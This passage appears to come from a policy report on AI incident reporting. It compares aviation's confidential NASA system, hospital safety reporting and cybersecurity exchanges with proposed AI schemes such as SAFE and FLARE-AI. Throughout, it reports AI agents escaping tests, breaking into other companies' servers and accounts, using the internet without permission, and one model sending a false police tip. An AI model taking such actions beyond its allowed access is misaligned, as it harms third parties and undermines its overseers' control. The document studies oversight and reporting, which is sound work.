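Even a wide trigger would apply only to the companies the law covers, and Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act covers too few. A threshold based on training cost does not account for a model's autonomy, the tools it can use or where it is deployed, and they would base the rules on those features instead. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a self-spreading computer worm. Matias and Zhang find this more concerning than the Hugging Face incident.

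Requiring developers to report also doesn't work for open models, whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI can search its own logs for misbehaving agents, but the developer of an open model has no logs of what strangers do with it. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to span the whole supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. By early 2026, they write, users had downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

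The argument is a strong criticism of relying on frontier rules alone, but a less persuasive reason to impose the same duty on everyone. A handful of developers can reasonably keep someone on call to report within 72 hours, but a small firm using an open model to handle its invoices may not know that an incident has occurred, let alone which state to tell. Matias and Zhang partly concede this when they call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and for common standards on what a report should contain.

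Article 73 of the EU AI Act can reach these firms because it depends on how a system is used, not on the computing power behind it. The provider of a high-risk hiring tool must report serious incidents regardless of whether the underlying model is open or closed, large or small. But the Act generally doesn't class an agent that does a company's bookkeeping or browses the web for someone as high-risk. If such an agent runs on an open model below the systemic-risk threshold, neither Article 55 nor Article 73 requires anyone to report serious incidents involving it.

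## Confidential reporting to a body that cannot punish

A company that does not want to report an incident can usually argue that the incident falls outside the legal definitions. Another approach is to make people willing to report, which American aviation has relied on since 1976. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), pilots and other aviation workers send accounts of hazards and their own mistakes to NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) promises not to use those accounts against them.

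### Why the regulator stopped collecting the reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Investigators found that a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

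The FAA set up a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and offered to waive discipline for most people who reported promptly. The programme met with distrust and got little response. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces the distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of near mid-air collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA then asked NASA, which could not punish anyone, to collect the reports instead. NASA started in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

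The FAA had offered a waiver before the handover too, so the waiver alone doesn't explain the rise. The change of recipient probably explains much of it, although the pilots' and controllers' associations also dropped their opposition then and recommended the system to their members. The near-collision study suggests that protection from punishment matters as well. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, then received so few reports that it abandoned the project. Both accounts come from industry witnesses who were defending immunity before Congress in 1979, so neither is neutral evidence.

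### From the form to the alert

Anyone can file a report, including mechanics, cabin crew and drone operators, but pilots sent about 69% of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, describes a fairly typical report. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, and Accascina thought he had clearance to enter a busy airport's airspace. The controller had actually told him to stay clear, and he flew through a corner of it. Nothing happened, but another pilot could mishear the same words with other aircraft in the way.

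NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules, describe what happens to a report like this:

1. The pilot fills in a form, online or on paper. An identification strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. They pick out accidents and crimes, which go to other agencies with the names still attached, and hazards that need an urgent warning.
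3. If something is unclear, an analyst may telephone the pilot.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing. It keeps no copy.
5. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the people or companies involved. They also group reports of the same event into a single record.
6. NASA adds the reports that merit detailed analysis to a public database and destroys the originals.

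The analysts include active and retired pilots as well as retired controllers and mechanics. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA does not let them work for the FAA or an airline.

After the fourth step NASA no longer has the pilot's name, so confidentiality doesn't depend only on NASA keeping its word. The FAA states that no breach has occurred under NASA's management. The drawback is that nobody can ask the pilot more questions later. NASA also doesn't check whether reports are true. According to William Reynard, who directed the system and described it in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, its mandate forbids analysts to contact other people to confirm or refute a report. ASRS collects reports and issues warnings, and leaves investigation to others.

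NASA issues urgent warnings as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as "For Your Information" notices. It sends them to whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport or an FAA office, and discusses the more important ones with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA cannot order anyone to act. In one early case that Eisenbraun describes, a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night descended to 3,500 feet with the controller's permission. He had to ask at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before he learned that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report. It told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

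In the reporting system's first quarter of operation, NASA received 1,464 reports and sent 130 bulletins, or one for every 11 reports. According to Billings, a founder of the system, recipients answered 108 of the bulletins and were acting on 70. In February 2026 NASA sent 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports, so it has to read a great many reports to find one that needs an alert. One reason may be that pilots and airports dealt with the more obvious hazards long ago. Many pilots now also probably file mainly to protect themselves.

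Everyone else learns from the public database and from a monthly newsletter, CALLBACK, which reprints instructive reports. Reynard thought this feedback was essential, because people stop reporting if they never see any result.

### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA makes two promises. It will not use a report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, except where the report concerns an accident or a crime. Lawyers call this use immunity. The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as a controller, and may find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will then impose no fine or suspension if the pilot meets four conditions:

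- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but they can't get a penalty waived every time. The FAA still records the violation when it waives a penalty, so the pilot can't get another waiver for the next five years.

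The waiver was originally much broader, and one person's timely report protected everybody involved in the incident. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He told Congress that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. The system's defenders answered that only about 3% of reports dealt with enforcement matters. Under the eventual compromise, the waiver protects only people who file a report themselves and have a clean record.

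Eisenbraun worried that the narrower waiver would lead some people to stop reporting. Some may have, but the number of reports NASA received still rose, from a little over 5,000 a year at the time to 106,087 in 2023. More flying and online forms must account for part of this growth, and airlines now also forward reports from their own programmes. Still, the narrower waiver did not ruin the system. Reynard later wrote that a reporting system might succeed without any waiver of penalties, but that "use immunity is essential".

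This distinction is useful for AI. A regulator gives up fairly little by promising not to use the report, since it can still punish whatever it discovers independently. It gives up more by waiving penalties, and the aviation record provides less reason to think a waiver is necessary.

### Does the recipient have to be private?

Pilots trust ASRS because the people who read the reports cannot punish pilots, do not work for their airline, and soon no longer know who filed each report. That trust does not depend on ASRS being outside government, since NASA runs it and the FAA funds most of its work.

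NASA's *ASRS*, a paper defending the model, warns against leaving incident reporting to companies alone. A company may suppress information that would embarrass it or help a competitor, and fear of liability can distort what its staff report. Other companies may never hear the lesson, as happened in 1974. Airlines do run internal programmes, usually in partnership with the FAA and a union. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* puts the number at 767, across 262 operators. At the time of NASA's paper, most of these programmes supported sharing their data with ASRS.

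In American medicine, the body that receives reports is often private. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created Patient Safety Organizations (PSOs), to which hospitals can send accounts of errors for analysis. Federal rules let almost any public or private organisation apply to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to be listed as a PSO. PSOs get no federal funding, according to AHRQ's *Patient Safety Organization FAQs*. The government checks them fairly lightly, relying mainly on their own attestations that they meet the requirements, as the Department of Health and Human Services explains in its compliance guide.

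Hospitals can be candid with PSOs because Congress protected what they send. The Act makes "patient safety work product" confidential and privileged so that providers can share it without fear of liability (Federal Register, 2008). In general, a patient who sues the hospital cannot obtain the analysis it sent to its PSO but can still obtain the medical chart, since the privilege does not cover original records.

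HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* surveyed 600 general hospitals, of which 79% replied. More than half worked with a patient safety organization (PSO), and nearly all of those found it valuable. The survey shows that private recipients can attract wide voluntary participation when a statute protects the reports. Its finding about value measures customer satisfaction, so it doesn't establish that PSOs have prevented injuries.

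### How much never gets reported

It is usually impossible to know how many events a reporting system misses, because nobody has a complete list. Hospitals are an exception, because the inspector general could identify harm to patients independently and then check whether each hospital's system had recorded it.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that hospitals' reporting systems captured 14% of the harm suffered by Medicare patients. The study covered 189 hospitals and patients discharged in October 2008, according to HealthExec's *OIG*. Staff did not consider 61% of the harm events reportable. Another 25% were of a kind they commonly reported but had not reported in these cases. Staff reported two of the 18 most serious events, which ended in death or permanent disability.

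In a later study, the inspector general examined 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found that hospitals had missed 49% of them, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports. The rise in the capture rate from 14% to about half may be partly due to a change in method, because the later study also counted events that hospitals had captured through other surveillance systems. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. They investigated few of the events they did capture, and made improvements after even fewer.

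Hospitals seldom reported even captured events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. The numbers are small, but mandatory reporting seems to have worked better than voluntary reporting, though both left most events unreported.

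These studies tested hospitals' own systems, not PSOs, but a PSO can learn only about what a hospital has noticed and chosen to send. The findings also suggest that fear is not the main obstacle to reporting. In most cases staff didn't think there was anything to report, and a promise of leniency would not change that. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and a safe harbour would not have helped it discover the tip sooner.

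A regulator could run a similar audit on AI developers if the developers kept their logs. Outside reviewers would read a sample of agent runs, count the incidents and near misses, and compare the count with the developer's own records. They would have to concentrate on riskier runs, such as hacking tests and tasks with internet access, because with incidents as rare as one in a million runs, a purely random sample of even 10,000 would probably contain none. The result would still be the first decent estimate of how much a developer misses.

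### When the reporter is an AI company

The ASRS model is weaker when applied to AI because the reporters would be different. Pilots report as individuals and mostly fear losing their licences. Most reports under an AI scheme would come from a few large companies, which worry more about lawsuits, rivals and bad publicity.

One difference between aviation and AI is liability. Reynard points out that the vast majority of aviation incidents create none, because a plane that flies too low and lands safely leaves nobody with grounds to sue. When an AI agent breaks into another company's servers, that company can sue, even if a regulator has promised not to punish whoever reports the incident.

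Anonymity is also harder to provide than in aviation, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. An ASRS report could come from any of thousands of pilots, yet the aviation associations still insisted that airline names and aircraft makes be removed from the data before they would support the system. If a bulletin described an agent that had escaped during a certain type of hacking test, competitors could probably guess whose it was. The recipient could wait and publish several similar reports together, but this would delay the warning. For urgent warnings, it may be more realistic to promise a company that its report won't be used against it than to promise anonymity.

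AI developers also have a weaker incentive to report. A pilot files partly because a controller may have seen the mistake and could report it. The waiver is worth having only if there is some chance of getting caught. AI providers have no equivalent of air traffic controllers watching them, as Justin Philip Flores notes in a comment below the CircleID article. A developer that holds the only logs may reasonably decide that staying silent is safer than reporting, even under a safe harbour. Log retention and outside audits would make silence riskier and so make a safe harbour more attractive.

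ASRS excludes accidents. If an AI scheme similarly excluded events that harmed outsiders, it would not cover the intrusion at Hugging Face, the best-known case of 2026. That case would go to an investigator, as an air crash does. The earlier warning signs at OpenAI would still qualify because, as far as anyone knows, they had harmed no outsider at the time.

An AI company is more like an airline or repair station than an individual pilot. Under a separate FAA policy, these businesses can disclose their own violations directly to the regulator and avoid a penalty if they fix them. This protection is much less certain than the pilot's. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA need not accept the deal and can still shut a company down if it doubts that the company is qualified to operate. An AI regulator would surely want the same power, for instance to stop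 a developer whose reports showed that it could not contain its agents.

### What a safe harbour could cover

GovAI's September brief recommends that governments pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reporting. A safe harbour could protect a developer from regulatory penalties, from the use of its report in civil suits, and from public-records requests.

Relief from penalties is the easiest of these for a regulator to grant but probably the least valuable to a large developer. SB 53 caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. A developer would care more about a penalty that stopped it from training or releasing a model, but a regulator should be most reluctant to waive that penalty.

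Protection in civil suits matters far more. The medical model suggests how to provide it without leaving victims helpless. A privilege would cover the report and the analysis written for the recipient, but not logs, internal messages or other records that would exist without the report. Hugging Face could then still prove what OpenAI's agents did to its servers, but could not quote OpenAI's candid explanation of why its staff had let the test continue. This would weaken Hugging Face's case, because such an explanation is good evidence of negligence. The argument for the privilege is that OpenAI might never write the explanation down without it.

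Only legislation can create a privilege like this. A private safety body can sign a confidentiality agreement with a developer, but it would still have to answer a valid subpoena. A state law might not protect the report in a federal case or in another state's courts, so a reliable privilege would probably need an act of Congress. Even that would not bind a court or regulator in Europe.

Exemption from public-records requests is less controversial, and California already provides it for reports under SB 53. Federal law exempts confidential business information, but a developer cannot be sure in advance that this will cover its whole report to a federal agency. The danger is that the lessons of an incident will be kept secret along with the report. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential and making lessons public by default, with narrow and time-limited exceptions. He would let the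 company involved correct errors and point out risks, but not decide alone whether publication is safe. He is criticizing SAFE, an industry proposal for sharing findings between companies, which in his view has no equivalent of NASA.

Any safe harbour needs exclusions. Aviation's exclusions for crimes and deliberate violations transfer easily to AI, and an AI version should probably also exclude recklessness, such as switching off a monitor to finish a test sooner. A confidential report should not replace a warning to the victim. Under that rule, OpenAI would still have had to inform Services Australia even if it had filed a report about the Medicare portal. A developer should also lose protection if it conceals material facts or misses the deadline. Aviation's ten-day deadline would need some adjustment, because the FAA counts from when the pilot knew or should have known, and the parties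 could argue at length over when a company that searches its logs only occasionally should have known.

### Would lawmakers agree to it?

Flores thinks immunity for AI providers would be "a hard sell to lawmakers" after weeks of disclosures about containment failures. This objection is fair, because a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace is a more sympathetic figure than a rich company whose agents have repeatedly broken into other people's computers. Voters may also suspect that the company would report only what was about to become public anyway.

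Accascina replies that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists. That is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a common record does not require immunity.

A better answer is to offer less protection. In 1979 Bond complained that people were escaping punishment for violations that others had witnessed, and Congress and the FAA settled the complaint by narrowing the waiver. Lawmakers could start with use immunity alone, which would leave regulators free to punish anything they discover from other evidence. They could also limit the immunity to near misses in which no outsider was harmed, which would exclude the most unpopular cases. In November the White House's task force reportedly advised agencies to limit the liability of companies that report, so political opposition may be weaker than Flores expected in August.

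GovAI's suggestion of a pilot would make the offer easier to accept. For two years, a few developers could report near misses to one agency with no enforcement role, and the trial would expire unless lawmakers renewed it. An audit of logs before and after would show whether developers were reporting a larger share of what happened. Without the audit, a rise in reports could mean either more candour or more failures. The trial might well fail, because a narrow promise from one American agency may not change much if developers mainly fear headlines and foreign regulators.

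### Employees as a second source

Most ASRS reports come from people who work for airlines, and they don't need the airline's permission to file. AI engineers could likewise report directly to a neutral recipient, so their employer couldn't keep an event quiet just by not reporting it. Employees might also mention things that a company's lawyers would remove, such as pressure to finish a test or an alarm that everyone had learned to ignore.

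AI engineers would need different protection. No regulator licenses them, so there is no licensing penalty to waive. They risk losing their jobs and perhaps being sued for breaching a confidentiality agreement. Removing their names from a report may not help much if only four people were on duty during the incident.

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees for reporting a danger, or to use contracts to stop them from reporting one. This protection covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public as a result of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send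 monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The protection is narrow, however. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who saw an agent escape might not qualify. The danger must also meet the act's definition of a catastrophic risk. An employee who had reported OpenAI's unauthorised internet access in May would have had trouble showing that it did. The protection also does not cover reports to outside researchers, journalists or a private safety body.

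A dispute at OpenAI shows why the list of recipients matters. On 9 October 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, one of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement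 about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reason to control sensitive information, particularly if it describes weaknesses that attackers could use, and approval to talk to an outside contact does not entitle staff to share everything. METR is not on SB 53's list, so even if the researchers' account is correct, what they told METR would probably not count as a protected disclosure under that law, though they may have other claims.

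Lawmakers could narrow this gap by listing approved recipients, much as the government lists PSOs. A listed body would have to meet security standards, which would address the company's concern about leaks. Employees would know before they spoke that the law protected them, and their employer could not later argue that they had told the wrong body. The protection would also have to cover near misses and any employee who saw one. Otherwise the people most likely to notice an early warning would still have to judge whether it threatened 50 lives before they could safely report it.

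## Information exchange between companies and pooled analysis

Protecting the people who report a failure does little for other companies unless someone passes the lesson on. In 1974 United warned its own pilots about the approach to Dulles, but TWA's crew never heard about the warning. An exchange (an organisation through which companies share incident information) is supposed to prevent this.

Frontier AI developers could have benefited from an information exchange in 2026. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission, and Gemini got into three companies' websites during a test. There is no public sign that either developer warned its competitors. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its own models had attacked real targets in tests that a configuration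 error had left connected to the internet. The disclosure came ten days after OpenAI's public notice about Hugging Face. Justin Philip Flores writes in a comment at CircleID that Anthropic had not been looking at its own logs before that notice. If he is right, a public scandal prompted Anthropic to look, and a private message in May or June could have had the same effect.

### How cybersecurity's exchanges work

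A 1998 US presidential directive encouraged critical industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). The financial industry opened its centre in 1999, and electricity, health care and others followed.

To join an ISAC, a company typically has to show that it belongs to the industry, sign a confidentiality agreement and pay dues that rise with its size. When it detects an attack, it sends the centre what it saw, such as the internet address the attacker used or a copy of the malicious file. It can usually do this without the other members learning its name. The centre's analysts check the submission, compare it with others, remove anything that would identify the victim and send the members a warning. A colour-coded label on each warning shows how widely recipients may share it, from red (nobody else) to clear (anyone), and most of the material never becomes public.

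Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) work partly because the company that reports an attack is its victim. A bank that reports a phishing campaign is describing someone else's crime, and it expects other banks to share their reports in return. A developer whose agent has broken into another company would have to disclose its own failure to its competitors while the injured company considered whether to sue. The ISACs' success is therefore fairly weak evidence that AI developers would share reports of such incidents.

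### The legal cover for sharing

Companies that share information about attacks run two legal risks. Antitrust authorities may suspect that competitors who meet regularly are fixing prices or dividing up a market, and customers may sue a company for handing over data about them.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces both risks in the United States. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", roughly the technical signs of an attack or a weakness, and protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It exempts these exchanges from antitrust law and exempts what companies give the federal government from disclosure under public-records laws. It also largely stops regulators from using the material to act against a company's lawful activities.

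Congress gave the act a ten-year term, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it about six weeks later and has since passed short extensions, one of which ran to 30 September 2026. In June 2026 the chairman of a House cybersecurity subcommittee still listed it among the legal authorities of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency (House Homeland Security Committee, *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Opens Hearing on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A company that wanted to rely on the act now would have to confirm that Congress had extended it beyond September 2026. Short extensions are a poor basis for an exchange because members can't be sure the protection will still exist when they next have something to report.

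The act would fit AI incidents poorly even if it were renewed permanently. The traces that OpenAI's agents left on Hugging Face's servers would probably count as threat indicators. Other developers could learn more from an explanation of why OpenAI's staff let the test continue after an alarm, but that explanation probably would not count. Anthropic's false police tip did not involve an attack on a computer system.

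Chris Meserole, director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, told Congress in June that antitrust constraints had prevented even basic conversations between companies about adversarial distillation, according to Legis1. Adversarial distillation means training a model on a competitor's outputs to copy its abilities. A bill introduced in the House on 23 July, with five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, would settle how antitrust law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026).

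Companies probably run less antitrust risk by telling a competitor about a model's escape than by agreeing on how to respond, for example by all dropping the same testing contractor or all delaying a release. Such an agreement might be sensible, but it is also the kind of joint decision that antitrust law is meant to prevent.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum runs the only information exchange now operating between frontier developers. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025, after about a year of work on its scope and legal protections (Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). xAI, one of only two companies that LawAI could identify as covered by California's SB 53, is not a member.

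Members can share information about flaws in models, such as ways of getting round safeguards, and about threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal or manipulate a model. They can also share information about "capabilities of concern", which include help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and a model's ability to act autonomously. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of this information, including improving safeguards, evaluations and monitoring. All must serve safety or security, so a member that learns of a rival's weakness is not supposed to use it to build a better product.

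In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and that the Forum had used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for biological and cyber risks. These benefits are plausible, but the Forum is describing its own work and gives no figures. The comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders cannot tell how the Forum enforces it, if at all.

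An agent's escape from a test could count as a flaw or as a matter of autonomy, so members can presumably share it, though they may not do so. In its May brief, the Forum argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels like its own, because a broad legal duty to report would overwhelm officials with reports of minor events. It also warns that companies will share less in an exchange if taking part can trigger a legal duty to report.

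The warning is persuasive, and lawmakers could address it by stating that a discussion inside an exchange does not itself start a reporting deadline. The argument about near misses is weaker. The Forum published it on 12 May, the same month as OpenAI's first sighting and the Gemini test. Both companies were members and had a private channel to the other members. They may have used it, but outsiders cannot know. If the law is to exclude near misses because companies will share them voluntarily, the Forum should at least publish how many its members shared each year.

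### SAFE, a draft exchange for incidents

A second group of companies, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has proposed an exchange built around incidents. The chipmaker NVIDIA launched the alliance on 27 July 2026, and eight days later the alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other alliance members developed the draft, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, is collecting comments on it.

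SAFE would be open to far more organisations than the Forum. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) lists model developers, businesses that deploy or buy AI, independent security researchers, critical infrastructure operators, and providers of cloud services, tools and evaluations. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers".

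Members would agree to report when an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Companies could not avoid reporting an incident by calling it unintended. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* quotes the draft as saying that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so an agent that mistook a real system for a simulated one would still have caused a reportable incident. Google called the Gemini intrusions "mistaken identity" and kept quiet about them, but a SAFE member would have had to report them.

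The definition is still a cybersecurity definition. Anthropic's model filled in a public visa form and sent a message to the police, and neither act was clearly an unauthorised entry into a system. The federal guidance on control incidents would cover both acts more clearly.

After an incident, a member would have to:

- notify the affected organisations as soon as possible, with 72 hours for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data;
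- send SAFE a first confidential report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to what Channel Dive quotes as "security, legal and investigative constraints";
- provide an update on its repairs within 90 days.

OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach no later than 12 August. If it had belonged to SAFE then, and if SAFE's deadlines run from discovery, its report to the exchange would have been due by 18 August and its public report by 11 September. It would also have had to tell Services Australia as soon as possible. OpenAI actually wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, one day before the deadline for the public report.

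Members would preserve the prompts, the agent's actions and tool use, logs, configurations, model and safeguard versions, credentials and permissions, records of who approved what, and a complete timeline. This is more than most of the laws require in a first report. But the duty applies only to incidents, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach. A company that deletes routine logs after a month would have had little left to preserve by then. SAFE would need a minimum period for keeping logs of all high-risk runs, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

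The exchange would then look for failures that recur across members and recommend controls. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking network access by default, listing permitted targets, independently checking that the test environment is isolated, and automatically stopping an agent when its permitted scope is unclear. Reviewers would also ask whether a cloud, testing or tooling partner had undermined a control the developer relied on. This matters because the same outside firm, Irregular, ran the Gemini test and reportedly had links to similar incidents at other developers.

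Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that the software around an agent is its "flight recorder" and that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system for pilots. The comparison is slightly inaccurate, since NASA uses written accounts and doesn't check them against flight recorders. SAFE would be closer to a different aviation programme, which pools flight recorder data.

### Whether SAFE would get the reports

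SAFE has no safe harbour. Its backers are relying on the existing habit of sharing in cybersecurity, and Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, says there has been "very little pushback". By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, but the companies with the most to disclose, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had not joined.

The three companies may have stayed out partly because the alliance takes a side in an industry dispute. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, describes open models and weights as foundational to secure AI, while the three companies keep the weights of their leading models closed. Several of the drafters also sell security products, so they have an interest in which controls SAFE recommends. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*,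 found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed the alliance. On 2 September the alliance moved under the Linux Foundation, which addresses NVIDIA's control but not the interests the members share. In its announcement, the foundation promises independent governance but does not say who would employ the analysts who read the reports and remove sensitive details from them.

Even without the big developers, SAFE could be useful to victims. If it had existed in July, Hugging Face, which helped write the draft, could have circulated what it saw on its servers, and other members could have searched for the same traces. OpenAI's agents had also got into accounts on four other services during the incident. Reports from two or three of those services might have revealed a common source days before OpenAI made the connection, although only OpenAI's records could have explained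 the cause.

In early September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments. Since then, the alliance has given no public sign that it has adopted the rules or begun taking reports.

### One report to many recipients

Both exchanges depend on companies noticing and sharing their own problems. Outsiders also find flaws, and a flaw in one model often exists in others. For example, a trick that defeats one model's safeguards will often defeat its competitors'. A researcher who wants to report such a flaw responsibly may have to fill in a different form for each of a dozen organisations, which can take a day or more. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that they collected different information, classified harm in incompatible ways and had different rules on disclosure. Many researchers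 apparently give up and post their findings on social media.

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting tool released in July 2026. It accepts any flaw or incident in a general-purpose AI system, so the reporter doesn't have to know whether the problem counts as a "vulnerability". Opening questions sort the report by type. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the relevant ones. The tool then suggests recipients, which may include several developers, security bodies such as CISA, and public incident databases. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. If the report concerns material that is illegal to possess, FLARE-AI does not accept the material and directs the reporter to the authorities.

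FLARE-AI was still a demonstration when it was released. It delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and for the rest it produced a file and a list of addresses. Anthropic, Google and the AI Incident Database were among those consulted on the design, which may help with adoption. In a future incident, FLARE-AI would be directly useful to an official in Services Australia's position who finds odd traces in a server log and does not know which developer to ask.

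An information exchange does more than route reports, but FLARE-AI does not investigate them and cannot make recipients read them. Sending a working attack to 12 inboxes also creates 12 places from which it could leak.

| | Frontier Model Forum | SAFE (draft) | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can submit | Six member companies | Any member, from developers to customers and researchers | Anyone |
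| What they submit | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Incidents and certain near misses, with preserved evidence | Flaws and incidents of any kind |
| Who hears | Other members | The exchange and affected organisations | Recipients the reporter selects |
| What becomes public | Occasional updates | Preliminary reports and recommended controls, where safe | Whatever the receiving databases publish |
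| Stage reached | Operating since 2025 | Request for comments, September 2026 | Demonstration, July 2026 |

### How aviation pools its data

Airlines pool data as well as exchange warnings. In 2007 the FAA and the industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which combines data from many airlines and searches it for hazards that no single airline could see. It now covers nearly all US airline flights.

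The airlines mainly contribute flight recorder data and staff safety reports. The recorders log speed, altitude, engine settings and many other measurements throughout every flight, and staff file their reports through the airlines' own confidential programmes. Analysts add radar tracks, weather data and other government records. Recorder data can show that a plane came in too fast, and the pilot's report may explain that a controller had asked for a late turn.

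MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, holds and analyses the data. It neither competes with the airlines nor regulates them. Under the programme's rules, the FAA cannot use the data to punish an airline, and a board of government and industry representatives approves what MITRE studies. An airline can compare its own rate of, say, unstable landings with the industry's, but cannot look up a competitor's. In the original design, each airline kept its flight data on a server on its own premises, and MITRE sent queries to that server.

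That last feature could suit AI developers, who would be reluctant to hand over millions of agent logs. A trusted third party could write a search for a warning sign, such as an agent contacting an address not on its permitted list. Each developer would run the search on its own logs under supervision and return only the counts and a few redacted examples.

One early ASIAS study pooled data from many airlines on the cockpit alarms that warn of high ground ahead. The alarms clustered over certain mountainous parts of Northern California, and the FAA changed its procedures there. A single airline, seeing only a few of these alarms, might have attributed them to pilot error.

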